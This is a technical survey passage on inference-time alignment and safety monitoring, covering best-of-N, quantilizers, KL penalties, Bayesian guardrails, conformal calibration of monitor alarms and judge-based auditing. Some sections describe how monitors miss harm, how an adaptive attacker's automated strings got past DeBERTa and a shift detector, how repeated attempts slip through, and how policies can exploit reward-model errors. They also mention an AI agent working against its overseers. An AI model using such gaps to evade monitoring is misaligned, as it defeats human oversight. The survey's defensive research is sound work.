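Block returned to the question a year later with Sriraman, in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). They report that well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the chi-squared sampler in the earlier experiments, on either accuracy or the number of draws. They measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one. They make the weak assumption that the reward model and the judge rarely disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. Under this assumption,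 tuned best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared sampler can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler rule.

Win rate is a reasonable metric for chat or creative writing, but it doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are. If one answer in 1,000 does enormous damage, the win rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. Sriraman and Block prove that a low rate of disagreement does not guarantee a good average reward, so their win-rate result is weak evidence about safety.

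*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and their scores have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, respectively. Above a score of 3, there are as many wrong answers as right ones. Above 5, there are more than 13 times as many, and the best of 3,000 answers scores above 5 about half the time. The paper derives a warning criterion for drawing too many answers that can be computed from the scores alone. The method for stopping early assumes that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and it may not work if wrong answers score higher on average.

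*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) chooses the amount of pessimism separately for each prompt. If high scores are rare, it behaves much like a softened best-of-N. If many answers crowd near the maximum score, it behaves like the chi-squared sampler. In tests with up to 1,024 answers per prompt, best-of-N eventually got worse, while the chi-squared sampler stopped improving early, which is the drawback of its protection. The adaptive rule reached a higher peak than the chi-squared sampler without best-of-N's later decline. Its estimate of the crowding is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers.

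Sometimes people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no score can represent such circular preferences. For this case, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) replaces the highest-scoring answer with a random mixture of the N answers, chosen so that no alternative is strongly preferred to it. The error bound is proportional to the error in the estimated preferences times a measure of coverage.

### Quantilizers

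Sriraman and Block recommend a simpler rule, which returns a random answer from the top 1/*M* by score. Drawing more answers then does no harm, because the developer sets *M* separately from the number drawn. If the reward model disagrees with the judge on 1% of pairs, choosing from the top tenth guarantees a win rate of about 85%. Above 12.5% disagreement, the guarantee is no better than the 50% that ordinary answers achieve against each other. The reward models in the robust preference experiments misjudged about a quarter of held-out comparisons, although some of the comparisons were probably mislabeled.

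This rule is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decade earlier as a safer alternative to maximizing a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. A quantilizer never picks an action more than 1/*q* times as often as the trusted distribution does, so it can't multiply expected harm by more than 1/*q*, for any non-negative measure of harm.

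Suppose one in a million actions sampled from the reference model is disastrous. With *q* = 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 per choice. A maximizer would choose the disastrous action every time if it had the highest score. The bound holds even if nobody can recognize the disastrous actions and the reward model scores them incorrectly. But someone who makes 10,000 such choices should expect up to one disaster.

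Best-of-100 has the same cap on harm as the quantilizer, since it can't make any answer more than 100 times as common. But its answers score lower, at the 99.0th percentile on average compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cap does better than the quantilizer.

### What a quantilizer gives up

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses the cap to guarantee a minimum level of performance. If hidden costs average at most *k* under the reference distribution, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*.

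| *q* | Average score | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 5.0 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 4.95 |
| 0.1% | 9.995 | −40 |

If the score is accurate, choosing from the top tenth instead of maximizing lowers performance by half a point, or 5%. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the score slightly but removes the whole gain in guaranteed performance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the choice of fraction as a knob that will "seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk, until (possibly sudden) failure".

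The guarantee requires limits on both the average harm from hidden effects and how good those effects can be. Without the second limit, a few actions with large hidden benefits could keep the average acceptable while others do unlimited damage. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the reference distribution has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

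Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. A one-legged robot got points for leaning forward instead of hopping, a car got points for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish, and a pinball player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, agents trained to maximize the score exploited it and did badly at the real task. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human games, did better than these agents. But only one, a hopper trained on the top 1% of human games, clearly beat imitation of all the human games. In the car and pinball games, quantilizing was somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, where the hidden effect could never be positive.

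A similar method works when the reward signal is corrupt in a few states. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent explores every state, then stays in a random one whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 1% of states have corrupt rewards, the threshold is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If many states have high true reward, the agent's average loss approaches zero as the share of corrupt states shrinks.

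### The reference model has to be safe

A quantilizer can multiply the reference model's expected harm by up to 1/*q*, so it offers little protection if that harm is already high. If the reference model sabotages one task in 50, the bound on the quantilizer's sabotage rate at *q* = 1% is 200%, which rules nothing out. The developer also can't measure a one-in-a-million rate directly without millions of trials and a reliable way to recognize harm.

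A language model is the obvious reference distribution, but it imitates many kinds of people and can also write things no person would. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that high-scoring outputs may come disproportionately from imitations of very capable agents, some of them misaligned or deceptive. It also argues that quantilizing is uncompetitive because it takes a lot of computation to add a little optimization. Choosing from the top 1% takes about 100 samples per output, and running a larger model might be a better use of that computation. The developer could reduce the computation per output by training a second model on the selected outputs, but the 1/*q* bound would then hold only to the extent that the second model reproduced the selection exactly.

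The cap also weakens quickly over a series of decisions, and MIRI lists repeated games among the weaknesses of ordinary quantilizers. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps, each with a probability of 1% under the reference model. The reference model takes all five about once in 10 billion runs. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% at every step could take all five in every run. If the developer instead quantilizes over whole plans, the chance is at most one in 100 million. But the developer must then generate and score about 100 complete plans to use one, and can't select again partway through the plan.

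### Why a KL penalty can fail

RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. This limits the average log ratio but not the largest ratio. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty is too weak if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows.

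Suppose the reward model overrates an answer from the reference model by more than *t* with probability 1/*t*³, for *t* of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A trained model that writes such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains about 15 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead writes answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains the same 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003. The model can therefore gain a large reward with almost no KL penalty, without writing better answers. If the probability of an error above *t* were e^(−*t*), making errors above 1,000 occur in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 10.

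The chi-squared penalty does detect this, because squaring the ratios gives much more weight to answers that the reference model almost never writes. The trained model's coverage coefficient is about 100,000 in the first case and about 100 million in the second. Best-of-N is also safer here than its KL divergence suggests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an upper limit on that divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. This is far above 0.15, yet best-of-1,000 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer to at most one in a million. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the risk of different optimization methods.

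Kwa and colleagues also studied selection by a threshold, as in a quantilizer. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true quality, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its original level, because almost all the selected answers passed the threshold due to errors in their scores. The 1/*q* cap on harm still holds, but selection no longer improves average quality.

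To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model overrates. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out larger errors.

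Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty leads to good outcomes if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. But in earlier experiments with small reward models, quality fell once the trained model moved too far from the reference model, probably because errors and quality were related. A developer can prevent unlimited rewards by clipping the score, but this causes problems when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, because a trading system, for example, could then receive the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

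### Pessimism over theories of harm

So far, the developer has had one reward model and a limit on its average error. Another approach keeps several theories of what is harmful and gives weight to the pessimistic ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate a safety rule, and rejects the action if that probability is too high. The theories can also differ about what the rule means, which keeps the system from committing to one wrong interpretation.

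Suppose that, after seeing the data, the oracle gives three theories probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Under these theories, an action has a 0.1%, 1% and 60% chance of causing harm, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.4%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would allow the action. A pessimistic guardrail uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. If it counts theories with a probability of at least 1%, its estimate is 60% and it rejects the action.

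Averaging over a small committee of theories is even riskier. If the oracle draws ten theories at random according to their probabilities, it leaves out the third theory 82% of the time, and the committee's estimate would then be at most 1%.

The guarantee assumes only that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero, and that the oracle updates the probabilities correctly. This is weaker than assuming that the most probable theory is right. Under these assumptions, the true probability of harm is no higher than the pessimistic estimate, as long as the true theory still counts as plausible. The drawback is that the guardrail can reject safe actions because of a mistaken theory.

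If the data are independent draws from one source, the probability of every theory that predicts the data wrongly shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so the premium falls over time. Theories that predict the data correctly but differ about a new action will all keep some probability, however much data there is.

An AI agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its observations aren't independent draws. The true theory may therefore never become the most probable one, but it is unlikely to become very improbable. If its prior probability is *p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ its updated probability never falls below δ*p*. This is because the reciprocal of the true theory's probability starts at 1/*p* and never rises on average as data come in, and such a non-negative quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/(δ*p*). For *p* = 10% and δ = 1%, the oracle has to include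 every theory with a probability of at least 0.1%. With 99% confidence, its estimate then remains an upper bound at every step.

The lower threshold makes the guardrail more restrictive, because up to 1,000 theories could qualify and any one of them can block an action. It may also never become less restrictive. A guardrail that rejects every action of some kind gets no evidence about what those actions would have done, so the theory behind the rejections can remain plausible indefinitely. The probabilities are also hard to compute, since the bounds assume enough computing power to approximate the oracle's beliefs over all the theories.

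## Calibrating a monitor's alarm without trusting its scores

A monitor gives each case a score, and the developer has to choose how high the score must be to raise an alarm. The simplest way is to treat a score of 5% as a 5% chance of harm, which relies on the strong assumption that the scores are accurate probabilities. Conformal prediction sets the threshold without this assumption. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the early 2000s, according to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). The method needs only the weaker assumption that the new cases and a set of labelled past cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. This holds, for example, when all the cases are drawn independently from one source.

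### A threshold from 99 transcripts

Suppose experts have identified 99 harmful transcripts of an AI agent's work, none of which the developer used to train the monitor. The developer has the monitor score these transcripts, then sets it to raise the alarm for any score at or above the fifth-lowest.

A new harmful transcript brings the total to 100. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new one's score is equally likely to have any rank. The monitor misses it only if its score is among the five lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

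This argument would hold even if the scores were random numbers, but the monitor would then also flag about 95% of safe transcripts. The table shows the false alarm rate at a 5% miss rate, assuming harmful and safe transcripts both have normally distributed scores with the same spread.

| Gap between average harmful and safe scores | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 standard deviation | 74% |
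| 2 standard deviations | 36% |
| 3 standard deviations | 9% |
| 4 standard deviations | 1% |

A better score makes the monitor more efficient, but the bound on misses holds however good the score is. If the scores are in fact accurate probabilities, calibrating without trusting them has only small disadvantages, mainly the work of labelling the transcripts and some randomness in the threshold.

The general method, split conformal prediction, works for any model that predicts a label. The developer chooses a measure of how badly a label fits a case, such as one minus the probability the model gave that label, and calculates this misfit for the correct label of each of *n* held-out cases. For a new case, the method returns every label whose misfit is no larger than the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these values. The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α and, if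 there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). The sets are larger for less accurate models.

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied nine methods of this family to language models that rate texts from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method's intervals contained the human rating of a summary 94% of the time for consistency and 93% for coherence. But the intervals were 1.15 points wide for consistency and 2.87 for coherence, so the coherence intervals covered most of the scale. Another method's intervals contained the human rating only 69–79% of the time on four small sets of reasoning problems, averaged over 30 random splits. Random halves of one dataset are exchangeable, so coverage this far below a 90% target suggests a problem in the implementation. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty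 Quantification* (2021) recommends checking for such problems by comparing observed coverage with simulated coverage.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to any bounded loss that never rises as the alarm becomes more sensitive. Suppose experts rate the damage in each harmful transcript from 0 to 1. The developer picks the highest threshold at which

(total damage in the missed held-out transcripts + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ 5%.

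The added 1 allows for the new transcript, which might do the maximum damage. With 99 transcripts, the total damage from missed ones can be up to 4, and the expected missed damage per new harmful transcript is then at most 0.05. The method can be too cautious by nearly 2/(*n* + 1), or 0.02 here.

### What the 5% covers

The 5% is an average over both new cases and possible sets of calibration transcripts, so the threshold a developer gets from one set may have a higher or lower true miss rate. A formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) implies that this rate follows a beta distribution, with parameters 5 and 95 in the example. It is above 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets and above 10% for about 2.5% of them.

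A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5% has to set the alarm threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, which lowers the average miss rate from 5% to 2%. If harmful and safe scores are three standard deviations apart, this change raises the false alarm rate from about 9% to 17%. The stronger guarantee also requires more data. For confidence 1 − δ and a miss rate limit of α, the minimum number of independent harmful cases is log δ ÷ log(1 − α), as Gao (2026) explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. A 5% limit at 95% confidence therefore requires 59 cases, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299 cases at 95% confidence and 99 for the average guarantee.

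The bound also averages over kinds of harm. Suppose 90% of harmful transcripts involve fraud and 10% involve sabotage. A monitor that catches all the fraud and misses half the sabotage has a miss rate of 5%, so it satisfies the bound. The developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind, but then needs at least 19 examples of each, including the rarest kinds, which are often the most worrying.

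A limit on misses doesn't limit false alarms. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful transcripts and has a 9% false alarm rate will raise about 95 correct alarms and nearly 90,000 false ones per million transcripts. The developer can calibrate on safe transcripts to limit false alarms instead, but a single threshold can meet both limits only if the score separates harmful transcripts from safe ones well enough.

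The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per step will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of ten-step tasks if the steps are independent. To guarantee a false alarm rate per task, the developer has to calibrate on the most suspicious score in each task.

### Thresholds on real monitors

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a monitor in which a second model scores an answer's safety while the first model is still writing it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, which is set by conformal risk control or by a stricter rule whose guarantee holds with high confidence.

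Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral 7B, which solved 26%. A model trained to check reasoning steps supplied the scores. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits for both models, and the monitor typically flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More complex monitors based on sequential tests caught more wrong solutions but flagged them later. When they calibrated on wrong solutions instead, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but there were many false alarms when that limit was low.

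As expected, better scores made the monitor more efficient. With false alarms limited to about 30%, it caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions using the step checker's scores, and around 50% using Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation. On FineHarm, a set of harmful and harmless exchanges, a checker trained on the same kind of data caught nearly all the harmful ones. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80%.

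Gao tested monitors that read an AI agent's internal activity to predict whether it will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One monitor ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, with thresholds set for 10% false alarms, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, which Gao describes as a mismatch between calibration and test. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed to certify a 10% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence, so the procedure set no threshold.

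### Reweighting for a known shift

The mildest failure of exchangeability is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input is harmful stays the same. Suppose a third of the 99 harmful transcripts involve coding, and that share rises to two-thirds in deployment. If the monitor misses only coding transcripts, its miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by counting each past case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. Coding transcripts here count as 2 and the others as ½. The developer picks the highest threshold at which

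(total weight of the missed transcripts + weight of the new one) ÷ (total weight of all 100) ≤ 5%.

For a new coding transcript, the total weight is 101, so the missed transcripts can weigh at most 3.05. If the lowest-scoring transcripts all involve coding, the monitor can miss only one of them, and the threshold drops from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method and estimated the weights from unlabelled inputs. With the true weights, the method gives the same result as the unweighted version when there is no shift, because every weight is then 1. But estimated weights vary by chance, and uneven weights reduce the effective number of cases, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the coding example, the effective number is 66 for 99 transcripts, so if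 there was no real shift, the developer has needlessly lost the equivalent of a third of the data.

### Bounds that weaken gradually

Sometimes the developer suspects drift but can't describe it. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* handles this by weighting past cases, with weights that the developer fixes in advance, such as higher weights for recent cases. If there is drift, swapping a past case with the new one can change the distribution of scores. The error rate can exceed its target by at most the weighted sum of the sizes of these changes, one for each past case.

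If each transcript counts 1% less than the next newer one, the 99 transcripts have a total weight of about 62. The monitor can then typically miss three of them instead of four. If no drift has occurred, the miss rate falls from about 5% to about 4%, and false alarms rise from about 9% to 11% at a gap of three standard deviations. The weighting also reduces how much old transcripts weaken the guarantee when they no longer resemble current ones.

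The developer can't calculate the distances without labels for the new cases, so they have to judge how large the excess could be. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces the usual total variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance is often much smaller, so the bound is generally tighter.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) combine both ideas. They turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and train a classifier to distinguish past prompts from a batch of new, unlabelled ones. They then use the classifier's output to weight the past cases. A new prompt's own weight can be so large that the method would have to return every possible answer, so they use the largest weight among the past cases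 instead.

The method was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, which gave 272 pairs of subjects for each of 16 open models. For several models, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised the median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but its answer sets were modestly larger on average. It changed little on this benchmark where ordinary coverage was already adequate, but in theory it can be more conservative. With an effective sample of 100, its coverage can exceed the target by up to about 9 points even if the scores behave identically in both subjects.

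### Unknown mixtures of groups

A developer may know which kinds of cases will arise but not how common each will be. The most cautious approach is to calibrate for the hardest group alone, much as group DRO trains for the worst group. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, tested this on photographs from 26 groups, mixed in 100 ways, with a coverage target of 95%. The cautious method met the target in every mixture but returned far larger prediction sets than necessary in most of them, including those with no difficult shift.

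Their own method estimates which groups a new case might belong to and weights the calibration data accordingly. It also met the target in every mixture, with much less excess coverage. The guarantee requires the group estimates to be right on average within every possible mixture, which is easier to achieve than building a perfect classifier.

Another version needs no group labels. It keeps only the past cases most similar to the new one (the closest 10% in this test), and it met the target in most mixtures. Wang and colleagues also used it to detect false answers by Llama 3 8B on mixtures of trivia and arithmetic questions. The share of false answers caught stayed close to the target across mixtures, but varied widely with ordinary calibration. When the shift is very mild, the methods with group labels return somewhat larger sets than necessary.

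### Adjusting the threshold over time

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) updates the working error level α*ₜ* after every case:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and err*ₜ* is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. For a monitor with a 5% target for misses and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working level by 0.475 points and each catch raises it by 0.025 points, so it takes 19 catches to offset one miss.

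The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After *T* harmful cases, the number of misses is

α*T* + (α₁ − α*ₜ*₊₁)/γ, with *t* = *T*.

Once the working level falls below zero, the monitor flags everything and misses nothing, so the level never falls below −γ. If the level starts at 5%, misses never exceed 5% of the harmful cases by more than 11. After 1,000 harmful cases, the monitor has missed at most 60, regardless of the order or source of the cases.

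The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the threshold and always stays below it, but the monitor then meets it by flagging all traffic about 95% of the time. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster right after a sudden change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds that cover shorter periods and don't require the developer to know how fast the distribution is changing.

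If there is no shift, the drawback is that the threshold moves needlessly. With a step size of γ = 0.005, the working level has a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 percentage points around the 5% target. A step size ten times larger reacts faster to real changes but triples this variation.

### Detecting shift in deployed safety classifiers

Adaptive updates require a correct label after every case, but a developer without labels can at least watch for changes in the scores. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raised an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. The test covered four classifiers and five types of shift in 800 runs, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones.

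In 86.8% of the runs, the alarm came after the shift began and a matching run without a shift raised no alarm. With windows of 100, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average. False alarm rates were 2–10%, depending on the classifier. The test was fairly easy, though, because most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless. When Leong used a more varied mix of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the varied mix lowered it to 2.6%.

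After an alarm, Leong's system tried to restore coverage by reweighting. This hardly helped for three of the four classifiers. The classifiers represent each prompt with 768 to 4,096 numbers, enough for the program that estimated the weights to separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every old prompt the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting. On paraphrased harmful prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to about 18%, and reweighting raised it by only 1.5 points.

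The exact weighted method would have returned every label here, which is useless but makes the problem obvious. Leong's version limited the weights and set the new case's weight to 1, so it failed without revealing the problem. Compressing each representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, another safety classifier. But all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the shifted ones harmful, so these figures don't measure performance under pure covariate shift.

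Once exchangeability fails, the quality of the score affects validity as well as efficiency. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose from a list of options and decline to answer when the risk of error seems too high. They set a limit of 10% errors among answered cases and tested it under several kinds of shift. Using the same calibration procedure, they compared a score trained to predict errors with the model's highest option probability. The error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with the trained score and in 5 to 15 with the highest option probability. With conformal sets, it exceeded the limit in 9 to 14, although these sets are designed to contain the right option, not to keep the error rate low among answered cases.

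### Missing labels and deliberate attacks

To measure misses, someone has to find the harmful cases the monitor did not flag. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, experts have to review about 190,000 random transcripts to find the 19 harmful ones needed to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 5%. By then, the agent and its tasks may have changed.

Incomplete labels can be worse than none for adaptive methods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that the long-run guarantee depends only on the recorded sequence of hits and misses. If the developer learns about harmful cases only when the monitor catches them, the record contains no misses, and each catch raises the working level a little. With the settings above, 200 catches raise it from 5% to 10%, and it keeps rising as the monitor becomes less sensitive.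 Harm discovered months later has a similar effect, because the threshold loosens in the meantime.

Developers can stage harmful cases instead of waiting for them, but then the guarantee covers only cases exchangeable with the staged ones. The weighted method assumes standard covariate shift. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that under this assumption, the new distribution is fixed in advance and can't depend on the calibration data. An attacker who probes the monitor and adapts to its threshold violates this condition.

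Leong also tested such an attack by searching automatically for strings of text that made DeBERTa, one of the four classifiers, score harmful prompts as safe. This worked on 47 of 100 prompts. When Leong fed 22 successful attacks into the stream, the shift detector monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs because the attacked prompts mostly scored like ordinary harmless ones.

Even attackers who can't adapt benefit from repeated attempts. If each harmful attempt independently has a 5% chance of going unnoticed, at least one of 14 attempts will go unnoticed about half the time. A developer who blocks the account or stops the agent after the first alarm removes most of this advantage, because the attacker then has to succeed before any attempt is caught.

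The developer can also calibrate on attacks by a red team, people who try to get past the monitor. The 5% then applies to attackers with similar methods and skill, and a new method of attack requires new calibration cases. For an AI agent that may be working against its overseers, the calibration cases would have to come from people or models imitating such an agent, and the developer has no real cases to compare them with.

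## Auditing failure rates with AI judges and continuous checks

A conformal threshold limits how many harmful cases a monitor misses, but a developer also needs to know how often the deployed system fails. Because human review is slow, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that labels each case as a success or a failure. Estimating the failure rate from the judge's labels alone requires the strong assumption that the judge is unbiased. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes a weaker assumption, that people have correctly labelled a small random sample.

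An ordinary significance test requires the developer to choose the sample size in advance and look at the result once, but people who run a live system check it constantly. Tests based on e-values stay valid however often they check.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Suppose an AI agent has completed 100,000 tasks. The judge labels all of them, and people label 400 chosen at random. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimate a mean such as the failure rate by

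human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other tasks − judge's rate in the sample).

If people find failures in 5% of the sample, while the judge flags 5.5% of the sample and 4.5% of the cases outside it, the sample probably happens to contain more failures than usual. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 5% + 0.8 × (4.5% − 5.5%) = 4.2%. Any constant bias in the judge cancels out because it shifts both of the judge's rates by the same amount.

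Let *Y* be the human label and *f* the judge's label, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With *n* human-labelled cases and *N* others, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*Y*) − 2λ Cov(*Y*, *f*) + λ²(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)] ÷ *n*.

It is lowest at

λ = Cov(*Y*, *f*) ÷ [(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)],

where it equals Var(*Y*)/*n* × [1 − ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*)] and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If ρ is 0.8 and *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance falls to about 36% of what human labels alone would give. The 400 human labels are then worth about 1,100.

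If the judge is useless, the covariance is zero, so the best λ is zero and the estimate doesn't use the judge's labels. The original PPI fixed λ at 1, which would double the variance if a useless judge's labels varied as much as the human ones.

The developer has to estimate λ from the human labels, which adds a little variance. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that PPI++ depends heavily on the human-labelled sample even with unlimited judge labels. For normally distributed scores, estimating λ multiplies the variance by (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 3), an increase of about 1% with 100 human labels and 14% with 10. Rare failures are harder to estimate. At a failure rate of 1%, a sample of 100 human labels contains no failures about 37% of the time. The estimated λ and the estimated failure rate are then both zero, whatever the judge reports.

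Another approach models the judge's errors directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models the labels using the failure rate, the share of failures the judge catches and the share of successes it wrongly flags, and estimates these three rates by constrained maximum likelihood. For example, if a judge catches 80% of failures, wrongly flags 1% of successes and flags 4.95% of all cases, the failure rate is (4.95 − 1)/(80 − 1) = 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses an imperfect judge to test whether a model's failure rate is below a required limit, and also describes a PPI version of the test.

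### Double robustness

Angelopoulos and colleagues relate PPI to augmented inverse propensity weighting, a method for missing data. Let *e* be the probability that people label a given case. The method takes the judge's label *f* for every case, adds (*Y* − *f*)/*e* for each case people gave a label *Y*, and averages over all cases.

This estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is right on average if either of two models is right. If the probabilities *e* are right, the corrections remove the judge's bias. If the judge is right on average for each kind of case, the corrections average zero even when the probabilities are wrong.

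Suppose half of all tasks are coding tasks that fail 8% of the time, and half are chats that fail 2% of the time, so the true failure rate is 5%. People label 10% of the coding tasks and 1% of the chats, but the developer wrongly assumes that every task had the same 5.5% chance of being labeled. The plain average of the human labels is 7.5%. With an unbiased judge, the doubly robust estimate is still 5%. With a judge that reports only half the true rate in each group, the estimate is 6.2%, because both the judge and the assumed labeling probabilities are wrong. With the correct probabilities, the estimate is 5% even with this biased judge.

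The error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is small when both are nearly right. In PPI, the developer knows *e* because they choose the labelled cases at random, so the judge can be arbitrarily bad.

### How much human work a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, when the judge and the people both give pass/fail labels, a judge can reduce the number of randomly sampled human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. This limit applies to any unbiased method of estimating the failure rate. If the judge agrees with the correct labels no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

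They also estimated the possible savings on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbots. The savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of pass/fail labels helped somewhat. The factor then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B.

High agreement between a judge and humans is weak evidence that the judge is useful. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes a random 95% of its answers, the judge and humans agree on 90.5% of the answers, even though the judge provides no information about which ones are right. Uncorrected judges can also rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that the ranking is exactly reversed when a judge marks yes/no answers by comparing them with its own and every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is. Better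 models then score lower because they disagree with the judge on more of the questions it gets wrong.

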